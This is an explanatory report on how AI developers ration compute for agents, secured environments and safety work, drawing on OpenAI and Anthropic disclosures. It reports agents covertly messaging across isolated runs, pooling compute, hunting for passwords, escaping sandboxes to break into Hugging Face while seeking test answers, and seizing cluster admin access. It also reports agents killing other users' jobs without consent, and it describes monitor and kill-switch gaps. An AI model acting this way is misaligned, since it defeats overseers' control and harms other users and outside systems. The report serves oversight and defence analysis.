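Anthropic reports its use of agents by number instead of in dollars. Aditya Soni reported for Reuters that about 30,000 were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that the count covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so the company's total was probably higher. If all 30,000 worked around the clock, they would do 90,000 eight-hour workdays of work each day. But an agent uses almost no inference while it waits for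 an experiment to finish, so the count doesn't measure how many chips the agents needed. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

### What these figures distort

A list price includes the provider's profit, so OpenAI spent less than $2,400 a day on its median researcher's tokens. If OpenAI earned $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving, as Anthropic did, producing $2,400 of tokens would cost it about $350. When customers are waiting for the same chips and would pay full price, the list price is a better measure of what the company gives up.

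Spending at list prices can also change when the amount of work doesn't. A researcher who switches from GPT-6.2 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra spends four times as much on the same number of tokens. A market-wide index of token prices also fell from over $2 per million tokens in June to 99 cents in early September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. Counting agent-workdays avoids this problem, but it treats an agent that spends eight hours repeating the same mistake the same as one that fixes a serious bug.

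OpenAI also asked research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If a team's output were proportional to its compute, agents would have to raise output by 43% to make up for losing 30% of the compute, since 0.7 × 1.43 = 1. If output grew only with the square root of compute, a 20% gain would be enough. None of the 101 respondents had to give anything up, and three months is too short for a team to feel the full loss of long experiments.

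The evaluation group METR (2026) considers it very difficult to accurately compare researchers' productivity with and without AI in an experiment. It also finds benchmarks of limited use, because most lack a good human baseline and because agents may solve textbook problems without being able to improve algorithms that laboratories have already optimized.

OpenAI estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. If attempts are independent and failures are easy to recognize, that halves the average number of attempts per success, from 4.3 to 2.2. But researchers choose which tasks to delegate. If they mostly delegate tasks that agents are good at, agents would succeed less often on the rest of the work. The models may also have improved more than the rise suggests, if researchers delegated harder tasks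 as the models got better.

### Budgets, limits and expiry

Companies outside the leading laboratories have had to limit agents' spending. ITPro reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months after encouraging staff to use as many tokens as possible, and then capped each user's spending. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a single developer's bill of about $43,000 a day, nearly twice the 90th percentile among OpenAI's researchers in October. Anthropic stopped its fixed-fee subscribers from using OpenClaw, a popular agent program, and similar tools because agents that make thousands of calls a day cost too much to serve on such plans.

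AI laboratories have published little about the limits they set for their own agents' experiments, but a scheduler needs only modest changes to enforce such limits. The most important change is to count each agent's use toward the totals for a person and a project. If two researchers share a cluster and one has a single agent while the other has nine, a fair-share scheduler that treats every agent as a separate user would give the second researcher 90% of the chips. If it instead counts each agent's use toward its owner's share, each researcher gets half. The same problem arises when a customer opens several accounts to get several shares of a model server.

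The scheduler must also charge subagents to the person whose agent started them. OpenAI's figures on concurrent agents already count them this way. The simplest budget rule is to let an agent give its subagents only part of its own allowance. An agent with 100 GPU-hours might give 20 to each of three subagents and keep 40. They could start any number of additional agents, but the total would still be 100 GPU-hours. If every new agent received its own 100 GPU-hours, the family of 85 agents would have 8,500.

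A budget limits how much compute an agent uses in total, but not how fast. An agent with 1,000 GPU-hours could use them all in one hour on 1,000 GPUs, before anyone noticed a mistake. A cap of 50 GPUs at a time would make the budget last at least 20 hours, so the owner could check the first results the next morning. The cap should apply to chips as well as to the number of agents, since 16 agents editing text may need far less compute than one agent running a large training job.

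Expiry limits the compute wasted by forgotten sessions. If an agent finishes on Friday evening but leaves a session open on eight GPUs, it wastes 480 GPU-hours by Monday morning, 60 hours later. At October's transaction price for an H100, that costs about $1,300. If the session closes after four hours unless someone renews it, the waste is at most 32 GPU-hours, or $88. Ai2's guaranteed running times work similarly. Expiry doesn't limit waste if an agent can renew its own sessions indefinitely, so renewal should require a person's approval or use up some of the budget.

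Strict limits also have drawbacks. Researchers whose budgets expire at the end of the month have a reason to find work for their last GPU-hours, and an agent that stops for approval at midnight sits idle until morning. A generous budget with a low cap on the number of chips in use at once avoids some of these problems, because ordinary work can continue while a mistake uses little compute in its first few hours.

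### Accountability and unapproved use

Attribution also matters for safety. If an agent deletes another team's data, the company has to find out who gave it the task, what the instructions were and which subagent took the action. That is possible only if every agent has its own identity. When agents use their owner's login, the company can't tell from the records which jobs were the agent's and which were the person's.

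The same records help detect unapproved use. If every job must belong to a chain of agents that starts with a person and a funded project, a job without one is immediately suspicious. So is a request for 500 GPUs from an agent whose task was to fix a bug. Agents must have no way to edit the records or raise their own limits. In July, OpenAI restricted its training systems after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

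An agent can stay within its compute budget while using the compute for the wrong purpose, and detecting this requires checking what the agent does. At Anthropic, a monitor screens every action on the platform before the agent carries it out. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. A second system reviews activity afterwards and, according to Mint, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, of which people see about 50. Spending limits are useful partly because they still apply when the monitor misses something.

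### Agents that share one budget

Agents that share a fixed compute budget still have to decide whose work comes first. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested how well they do this when each agent works for a different person. In the setting closest to a research cluster, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight token budget that was too small for all their jobs. In one of the 25 scenarios, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but a budget of only 100 million. Agents could submit, shrink, cancel or kill jobs, including one another's. They could infer a job's importance only from the deadlines and consequences its owner described.

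Paliskara and colleagues compared teams of agents, one per user, with a single coordinator that received everyone's requests. They scored the value of the jobs finished by morning as a percentage of the value of the best possible plan. Some jobs had two stages, and the second could start only after the first, so a team could waste much of the budget by starting too many jobs and finishing few.

With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the possible value, teams whose agents could message one another achieved 30%, and teams without messaging achieved 7%. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

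Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 82% to 25%. Some agents killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this about four to seven times per trial, while Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Trials with such interference usually scored higher than other trials of the same scenario, so a company that judged its agents only by total output might reward the interference.

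The study had three other settings. In a merge queue, four agents had software fixes to add before a deadline, but the test machines couldn't process them all in time. In a clinic with a full calendar, agents had to find appointments for urgent patients and rebook the patients they displaced. In the third, personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, and the coordinator honored one user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did. The table gives results for teams that could communicate. The clinic figures are the percentage of cases in which both the urgent patient and the displaced one got appointments.

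| Setting | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merge queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

More communication did not always help. In the clinic, where agents also shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without messages. Clear authority and priorities helped more. For the token budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader, an agent with no jobs of its own, and every version of this change improved the Claude teams' scores. When they also told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight users beat the coordinator, but the largest teams didn't. In the merge queue, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's priorities did about as well without a leader as the best teams did with one.

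The simulations used invented jobs and models older than those now in use. Another Claude model judged whether agents had consented to losing their jobs, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check its judgments against people's. The shared budget also had no quotas for individual users, which a real cluster would probably have. The results are therefore good evidence for quotas and stated priorities, but weaker evidence of how agents would behave once a scheduler enforced them. Even the Opus 5 coordinator missed more than a third of the possible value, whereas the researchers' program could find the best plan by comparing combinations of jobs because it had a numerical value for each one.

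Identical agents can also fail by all making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could together complete up to eight jobs. Groups running Sol, an OpenAI model, completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average was 5.12 when every agent in a group saw the same number in its prompt and 7.25 when each saw a different number. With Google's Gemini, the averages were 5.04, 5.50 and 7.25, in the same order. The agents requested the main resource about equally often with shared and different numbers, so the improvement came from spreading those requests more evenly across groups. Different numbers had no effect on agents running Anthropic's Haiku, which chose the main resource every time.

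### What people still decide

People still set the main priorities at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI says its staff choose research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. High-level planning accounted for very few of its agents' output tokens through August. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of research and development work in August, up from about 1% early in the year. Claude leads work when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which it worked fully autonomously.

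Researchers also credit people with most of the important ideas. According to iXBT, OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers said humans came up with all the main ideas behind their parts of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some specialists in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had developed ideas with Codex, and one said an agent had suggested important ones.

Agents make many of the smaller decisions that determine how a compute budget is used, such as which experiment to run next and when to stop it. In an Anthropic test of difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgment about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. These success rates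 give a laboratory good reason to let agents monitor its large runs and have a person approve each launch.

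## How access to secured and monitored environments is rationed

An OpenAI researcher who wants to experiment on one of the company's strongest models needs both free chips and permission to run that model in a particular environment. OpenAI decides where a model is allowed to run based partly on how capable it is. Idle chips in an ordinary research cluster are useless for a model that isn't allowed to run there, so secured capacity can be short even when other chips are free.

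### Capability decides where a model may run

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has two thresholds. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before releasing it. A model that reaches "Critical" also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision.

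According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Such a model could do harm long before release, because developers let models run code during reinforcement learning and testing.

The rule is awkward to apply because a developer finds out whether a model can break into computers by having it try. In a weak environment, the first clear evidence may be a real break-in, so the developer has to restrict the model before it is sure what the model can do. OpenAI restricted Astra, its most capable line of models, on preliminary evidence on August 7, 2026, and confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. Acting early risked hampering some research unnecessarily for 25 days, but waiting would have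 left a Critical model in weaker environments for that time.

### What a secured environment adds

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the main controls. OpenAI runs model-written code in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, to contain any damage. Network restrictions keep risky work away from the internet and the company's other systems, and OpenAI tries to arrange them so that compromising one program isn't enough to get out. It has also cut back standing privileges, the permissions that people and programs hold all the time, so that a stolen password gives access to less. Security logs let investigators reconstruct what happened.

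Automated monitoring runs while the model is working and uses compute of its own. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower systems that use more compute, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after it is first flagged.

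Some of these controls conflict. Logging and login checks need connections between the secured cluster and other systems, and each connection is a possible way out of the cluster. OpenAI kept a few connections for these purposes after its July incident. When it later had its own agents attack them, the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

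Engineers must also adapt each workload before it can run in the new environment, so their time can be scarcer than the secured chips. Suppose one team needs a week to move a safety evaluation and four weeks to move a training experiment. Moving the evaluation first delays the experiment by one week, while moving the experiment first delays the evaluation by four. The experiment should go first only if delaying it by a week does more than four times as much harm as delaying the evaluation by a week.

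### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August 2026

OpenAI's restrictions followed a serious failure to isolate its agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately in training runs in May and June found a way to leave one another messages in a shared service for installing software. In July, during tests of hacking ability, agents exploited flaws in OpenAI's systems to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to the test. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

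This was also a failure of compute allocation. OpenAI had given each agent resources for one task, but the agents used the messages to pool compute across separate runs. Some stopped working on their own tasks and looked for passwords or access that might help the group. In early July, the agents' heavy use of the shared service made it unavailable. A sandbox that really isolates an agent also keeps the agent's compute on its intended task.

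OpenAI had monitors for many of its training runs but not for these tests. It later found that its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise the infrastructure around it. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. Risk can therefore depend as much on the setting a model runs in as on its capability, and a rule based only on capability will miss some of that risk.

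On July 20, OpenAI shut down the container service that its training runs relied on for isolated environments to run code. It also paused the use of frontier models in research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then examined workloads one by one to decide which could resume. Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release stopped for two weeks.

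The August rules depended on the model and the type of work. "Sol" refers to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

| Type of work | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Training by reinforcement learning, or evaluation, with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol | monitoring |
| Any other use of Astra with tools, from August 7 | monitoring |
| All work with Astra, and all work related to hacking | the strictest security environment |

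By August 18, some of Astra's training and evaluation met the strictest standard, but engineers had yet to move and upgrade a significant number of workloads. OpenAI moved safety work and alignment work (the effort to make models behave as their developers intend) first. Some of this work had to come first anyway, because OpenAI wanted results from smaller runs and evaluations before starting its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was still on hold in late August.

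Giving safety work priority gives researchers a reason to label other work as safety work, just as Ai2's researchers marked every job as high priority. Similarly, a capability threshold gives them a reason to rate a model just below it. Both rules therefore require someone other than the researcher to classify the work or the model.

### What happened to the GPUs

OpenAI reported how the August 7 rule affected its reinforcement learning workloads. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell a further 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall.

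These percentages are enough to work out the relative size of the two groups. Let A be the number of GPUs that Astra-class models had before the rule and B the number that other models had. Then

0.172B = 0.85 × 0.592A, and so B ≈ 2.9A.

Astra-class models had about a quarter of the GPUs before the rule and about a tenth afterwards. The total fell by 0.15 × 0.592A, or 0.089A, out of 3.9A, which is about 2%. OpenAI gave no absolute numbers, but for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs the change would look like this:

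| | Before the rule | Following week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 2,550 | 1,040 | −1,510 |
| Other models | 7,450 | 8,730 | +1,280 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,770 | −230 |

One reading is that the rule worked as intended. OpenAI wanted to stop a possibly Critical model from running in environments that weren't ready for it, and most of that model's work stopped within a week. The rule didn't limit other research, so using the extra GPUs for other models didn't violate it and made use of chips that would otherwise have sat idle.

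The other reading is that the rule redirected research without slowing it much. Researchers who couldn't use Astra found other uses for the compute, and an experiment on a weaker model may reveal a training method that later improves Astra. On this view, restricting the most capable models to slow AI development would probably shift much of the compute to developing other models. OpenAI drew a similar lesson and wrote that discussions about the pace of AI should cover how developers use the compute that restrictions free up.

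The figures support the first reading but can't establish the second, because a GPU on another model may contribute less to research. Researchers had presumably chosen Astra because they thought it was the better use of the chips. If an hour of the replacement work was worth half an hour of work on Astra, the cluster in the table lost the equivalent of 870 GPUs of Astra research (1,510 − 0.5 × 1,280), or about 58% of what the rule took away.

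The comparison also covers a single unusual week. Most of Astra's compute between July 20 and August 6 went to testing the new safety and security measures, so some of the 59.2% may reflect tests that had finished. If the two-week pause began on July 20, it ended on August 3, and work on other models may have been growing again anyway. The figures exclude the initial training of models and the serving of customers, and they count all GPUs that researchers had, whether or not they were in use.

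The July shutdown closed a container service that many kinds of training needed, and OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning compute fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. Researchers could switch to another model when OpenAI restricted Astra, but they had no quick substitute for the container service. A restriction probably slows research more when it covers something that most projects share.

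Moving work from Astra to weaker models didn't remove the danger. The model behind most of the July break-in was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The August rules required monitoring when such a model used tools in training or evaluation, but required the strictest environment only for hacking-related work.

### A second pause and Control Room

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on September 20, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It reached an external chatbot. This time a monitor detected this and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as staff expected. They were unsure whether it should have, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

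OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and some of their other tool use, for 11 days. It resumed on October 1 with training cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new defenses during the pause. These attacks also took compute. The models found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed.

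In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that gives each research job permission to use a model and can revoke that permission. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), any job in which a model acts as an agent must first have an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough to run. Control Room gives the job an identification number when it starts. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether that number is still valid. If a person or a monitor has ended the job, the model produces nothing more for it.

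The job's program may keep running, but it can't make new decisions without the model. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because research programs are numerous, change often and belong to many teams. A check inside each program would depend on every team getting it right.

A job can continue for up to 35 seconds after the order to stop, because the software stores recent permissions instead of checking every request with Control Room. This figure isn't directly comparable to the two and a half hours in September, because the 35 seconds start only after someone or something has decided to stop the job, and much of the September delay came from confusion about that decision. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published how often Control Room has ended jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms.

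If Control Room fails, the models stop answering. This is safer than letting jobs run without supervision, but it makes research depend on one service. If Control Room were down 0.1% of the time, every job it covers would lose about 43 minutes a month. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that this rule already applied to research on frontier models and would soon cover the rest. OpenAI also keeps checking for models that run outside the system, since Control Room can't stop them.

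By December, OpenAI was training frontier models again, but under tighter conditions than in the summer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, sets out three stages: research in sandboxes, use by employees, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI trains models without live internet access and monitors every internal use of its frontier models with tools.

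The restrictions delayed some products but didn't stop releases. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model didn't stay within its instructions and permissions well enough, and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Secured capacity may become scarcer as more models need it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that both models are Critical in cybersecurity. In August, researchers who lost access to Astra could turn to models below the Critical threshold. If OpenAI requires the strictest environment for every Critical model, researchers who can't get a place there to use Astra will no longer be able to switch to the latest Sol.

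### How Anthropic restricts its models

Much of what Anthropic has disclosed concerns its screening of individual actions, which blocks a few before the agent carries them out. Blocking an action may set the agent back only one step, whereas pausing a workload stops everything the agent was doing. Screening therefore lets more research continue, provided the monitor recognizes harmful actions. The number of blocked actions does not indicate how many harmful ones the monitor missed.

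Anthropic proposes three measures of agent oversight: how much agent activity its systems monitor, how long a review takes, and how often the systems flag something. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that the system that reviews activity afterwards flags one or two cases per thousand. People see very few of the flagged cases, so Anthropic relies heavily on automated systems to separate serious cases from harmless ones.

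Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training exercises after four of its models got into real companies' systems, according to The Indian Express (2026), which drew on the company's prospectus. This happened during security exercises that lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, because an outside testing environment had internet access it wasn't supposed to have.

The prospectus also discloses that Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. This is probably the delay Anthropic described to Axios in November, as relayed in Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). OpenAI's pauses had a different purpose. In initial training a model learns to predict text and usually takes no actions, so the main worry is that someone will copy its weights. The protection has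 to be ready before training starts, because moving a run that uses thousands of chips halfway through would be slow and expensive.

Anthropic had strong reasons to find other work for any chips the delay left free. Leaving 10,000 H100s idle for 30 days would cost about $20 million at October's rental price, and Anthropic was short of compute for customers. But a secured cluster that engineers are still rebuilding may be unsuitable for customer requests, so the delay may have wasted more chip time than OpenAI's restriction on Astra did.

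### Could hardware prove where a model runs?

Nearly everything public about these restrictions comes from the companies, and outsiders can check only what a company lets them see. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this when they published in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators a place inside the company. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR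 had found most informative.

Hardware attestation might let outsiders check some facts without seeing everything else. The chip's maker builds a secret key into each chip. An outsider sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns that number with a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, signed with the secret key. The outsider can confirm the signature with a public key from the maker and compare the fingerprint with an approved one. The random number prevents the developer from reusing an old reply. Chips such as the H100 already support a form of attestation, but the ordinary processors beside them need it too, because much of the software runs on them.

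A valid reply shows that a genuine chip has loaded approved software. To show which model the chip is running, the reply would also have to include a fingerprint of the model's weights. That could work for a finished model, but training changes the weights at every step, so nobody can approve their fingerprint in advance. The fingerprint also doesn't show what a model can do, so someone would still have to test the model to decide which environment it needs.

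The reply doesn't contain the chip's location either, but its timing limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can't be more than 100 kilometers away. This could confirm that a chip is near a particular data center, but not that its network is closed.

It is harder to show that a model isn't running anywhere else, because valid replies from declared chips don't rule out its use on undeclared ones. A stronger scheme would encrypt the weights and release the key only to machines that pass attestation. If an outside body held part of the key, the developer would need that body's help to load the model elsewhere, unless it had kept an unencrypted copy. Developers might well refuse this arrangement, because a failure or dispute at the outside body could halt their research.

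Attestation also can't detect flaws in approved software. In July, OpenAI's agents exploited flaws unknown to the company in software it had chosen to run. In September, the model escaped through an error in a network setting, which a fingerprint of the chip's software wouldn't normally cover. Attestation could have returned valid replies in both cases.

Attestation would be more useful for confirming that a developer still runs software that auditors have already inspected. Research programs change too often for this, but the software that runs OpenAI's models is more uniform and contains the check with Control Room. Auditors could inspect that software once, then use attestation to see which of the declared chips were still running the same version.

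## Why and how capacity is reserved for safety work

Reserved capacity is compute that a company keeps for a stated purpose, so that other work can't compete for it on equal terms. A company might reserve some for monitoring its models, evaluating them before release, investigating incidents, or researching model safety. It could instead put this work into the ordinary queue with a high priority, which leaves no chips idle when there is no safety work. A reserve is justified only if it does something that priority can't, which depends on the kind of work.

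### Monitoring

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it checks. At that rate, a pool of 1,000 units of compute supports about 833 units of inference (1,000/1.2) and 167 of monitoring. If only half the inference needs monitoring, the average overhead falls to 10% and the pool supports about 909 units of inference.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of its total compute it monitors and won't charge customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, points out that the monitoring overhead isn't 20% of all internal inference. It is also less than 20% of a whole training run's compute. If 70% of a reinforcement learning run's compute goes to generating attempts and the rest to updating the model's weights,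 a 20% overhead on the attempts adds 14% to the run.

The overhead probably changes from week to week, because it depends on how many cases OpenAI's detectors pass on to its more expensive automated investigators. Let d be the detectors' compute as a fraction of the work they check, e the fraction of the work they pass on, and r the compute that investigators use for each unit they examine. The overhead is

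d + e·r.

With invented values of d = 2%, e = 6% and r = 3, this comes to 20%. If e doubles to 12% one week, the overhead rises to 38%. The 833 units of work then need 317 units of monitoring but have only 167, so unexamined cases pile up and alerts arrive late.

A fixed reserve is therefore too small when monitoring matters most. Giving monitoring first claim on the whole pool, and starting new work only if enough compute remains to check it, works better. In the bad week, the scheduler would cut the monitored work to 1,000/1.38, or about 725 units, which would leave enough compute to monitor all of it.

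Anthropic's main monitor makes reserving compute for monitoring nearly automatic, because it screens each action before the agent carries it out. A shortage of monitoring compute therefore slows the agents, which gives the people waiting for them a reason to fix it. When a monitor reviews actions afterwards, a shortage delays only the alerts.

### Evaluations before a decision

Evaluations need a lot of compute for a short time, usually by a known date. Suppose a set of tests takes 20,000 GPU-hours and the meeting to decide on a release is five days away. The tests need 167 GPUs for all five days. If they get only half of that for the first three days, they need 292 GPUs for the last two. More GPUs can't always make up for a late start, because a test in which an agent works for three days has to begin at least three days before the meeting.

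Booking capacity for those five days would work as well as a permanent reserve, and raising the job's priority as the deadline approaches might too. With deadlines added to the Gavel scheduler, every simulated job finished on time.

It matters more whether the company waits for the test results before deciding. If it will release the model on schedule anyway, the teams behind the release have no reason to give up chips for testing. If the release can't happen without the results, a delay in testing delays those teams too, so they will want the tests to have enough compute. In August, OpenAI made its largest planned reinforcement learning run wait for such results.

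### Incidents

Developers can't predict when an incident will happen, so they can't book compute for a specific time. OpenAI's staff have only 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm and may need compute immediately, for example to search thousands of agents' transcripts or rerun what a model did.

Giving investigators high priority gets them chips quickly if the scheduler works and they can trust the machines. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. When an intruder may control the scheduler, investigators can't rely on it to find them chips. Pausing the affected work frees plenty of chips, but they may be in machines that investigators no longer trust. The risk of such a compromise is the best argument for keeping some chips physically separate, with their own login system.

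The waiting-time formula for a single queue, T = S/(1 − ρ), gives a rough size for such a reserve. Suppose investigations arise at random, one every 100 hours on average, each needs an average of 2,000 GPU-hours, and the whole reserve works on one at a time. With 200 GPUs, an investigation runs for an average of S = 10 hours, and the reserve is busy ρ = 10% of the time. The average time from request to completion, T, is then 11.1 hours, including 1.1 hours of waiting.

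| GPUs in the reserve | Time busy | Average wait | Average time to a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 27 hours | 67 hours |
| 100 | 20% | 5 hours | 25 hours |
| 200 | 10% | 1.1 hours | 11.1 hours |
| 400 | 5% | 16 minutes | 5.3 hours |

Each doubling of the reserve cuts the wait by more than three quarters, because investigations finish sooner and overlap less often. Only the largest reserve in the table keeps the average wait under 30 minutes, and it is idle 95% of the time.

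Real waits could be longer, because incidents tend to cluster when one flaw affects many jobs on the same day, and because an investigation won't always run twice as fast on twice as many chips. But a smaller reserve might be enough if the company interrupts minor investigations for serious ones.

### Safety research

Most safety research has no fixed deadline, so its turn may never come in an ordinary queue for compute. When researchers want two or three times as many chips as there are, as at Ai2, most requests have to wait, and a safety experiment competes with projects that could bring in revenue next quarter. Anthropic acknowledges in its draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on safety investments are unclear, according to The Indian Express. Some of the benefit also goes to people outside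 the company whom a dangerous model might harm, so a company that counts only its own gains will do too little of this research.

A guaranteed share gives safety researchers a limited amount of compute that they can plan around. Top priority would let them submit as many experiments as they liked while everyone else waited.

Anthropic already seems to protect model development in a similar way. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* summarizes an interview in which Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company won't let compute for model development fall below a set floor, even if that makes customers harder to serve. The floor limits how much compute customers can take from research, but a large training run could still take compute from safety research.

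### OpenAI's pledge to its Superalignment team

The best-known attempt to reserve compute for safety research failed. In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would work on controlling future AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team's leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people.

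That month, Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised. The team got its compute from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. It could request extra "flex" compute between budgets, but executives routinely refused. Kahn's sources said the shortage kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

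Fortune's sources were anonymous, its story has no figures for how much compute the team used, and OpenAI didn't respond to its questions. But about six people agreed on the main point, and Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Five said the shortage got worse after Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, but another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

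It is harder to say whether OpenAI had broken its promise by then, because the promise had several possible meanings. One source told Kahn that the team never learned which one applied. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, the team might have been entitled to any of these amounts:

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
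| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Most of it in the last year | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 |

Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team one unit in the first year and said until 2027 that the rest was coming.

It was also unclear what the 20% applied to, since "secured" compute could mean only the chips OpenAI was running or also include chips it had on order. Because the base was fixed in July 2023, the pledge shrank as a share of OpenAI's total compute. Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025. At that rate, 20% of the 2023 total would be 5% of the total a year later and 1.25% after two years. Even the most generous version of the promise would soon have given the team only a small part of the company's compute.

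Finally, there was no agreed way to measure what the team received, and the executives who refused its requests were also responsible for the projects competing for the same chips. The team depended on Sutskever's influence, which disappeared after the vote. OpenAI could have promised 20% of the GPU-hours on its research clusters each quarter, as counted by the scheduler, and named someone outside research management to review any shortfall. Anyone with access to the records could then have checked whether it kept the promise.

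### What Anthropic's 6% means

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). This figure measures past use and is not a promise about future use. Safety work here includes alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of how models work internally).

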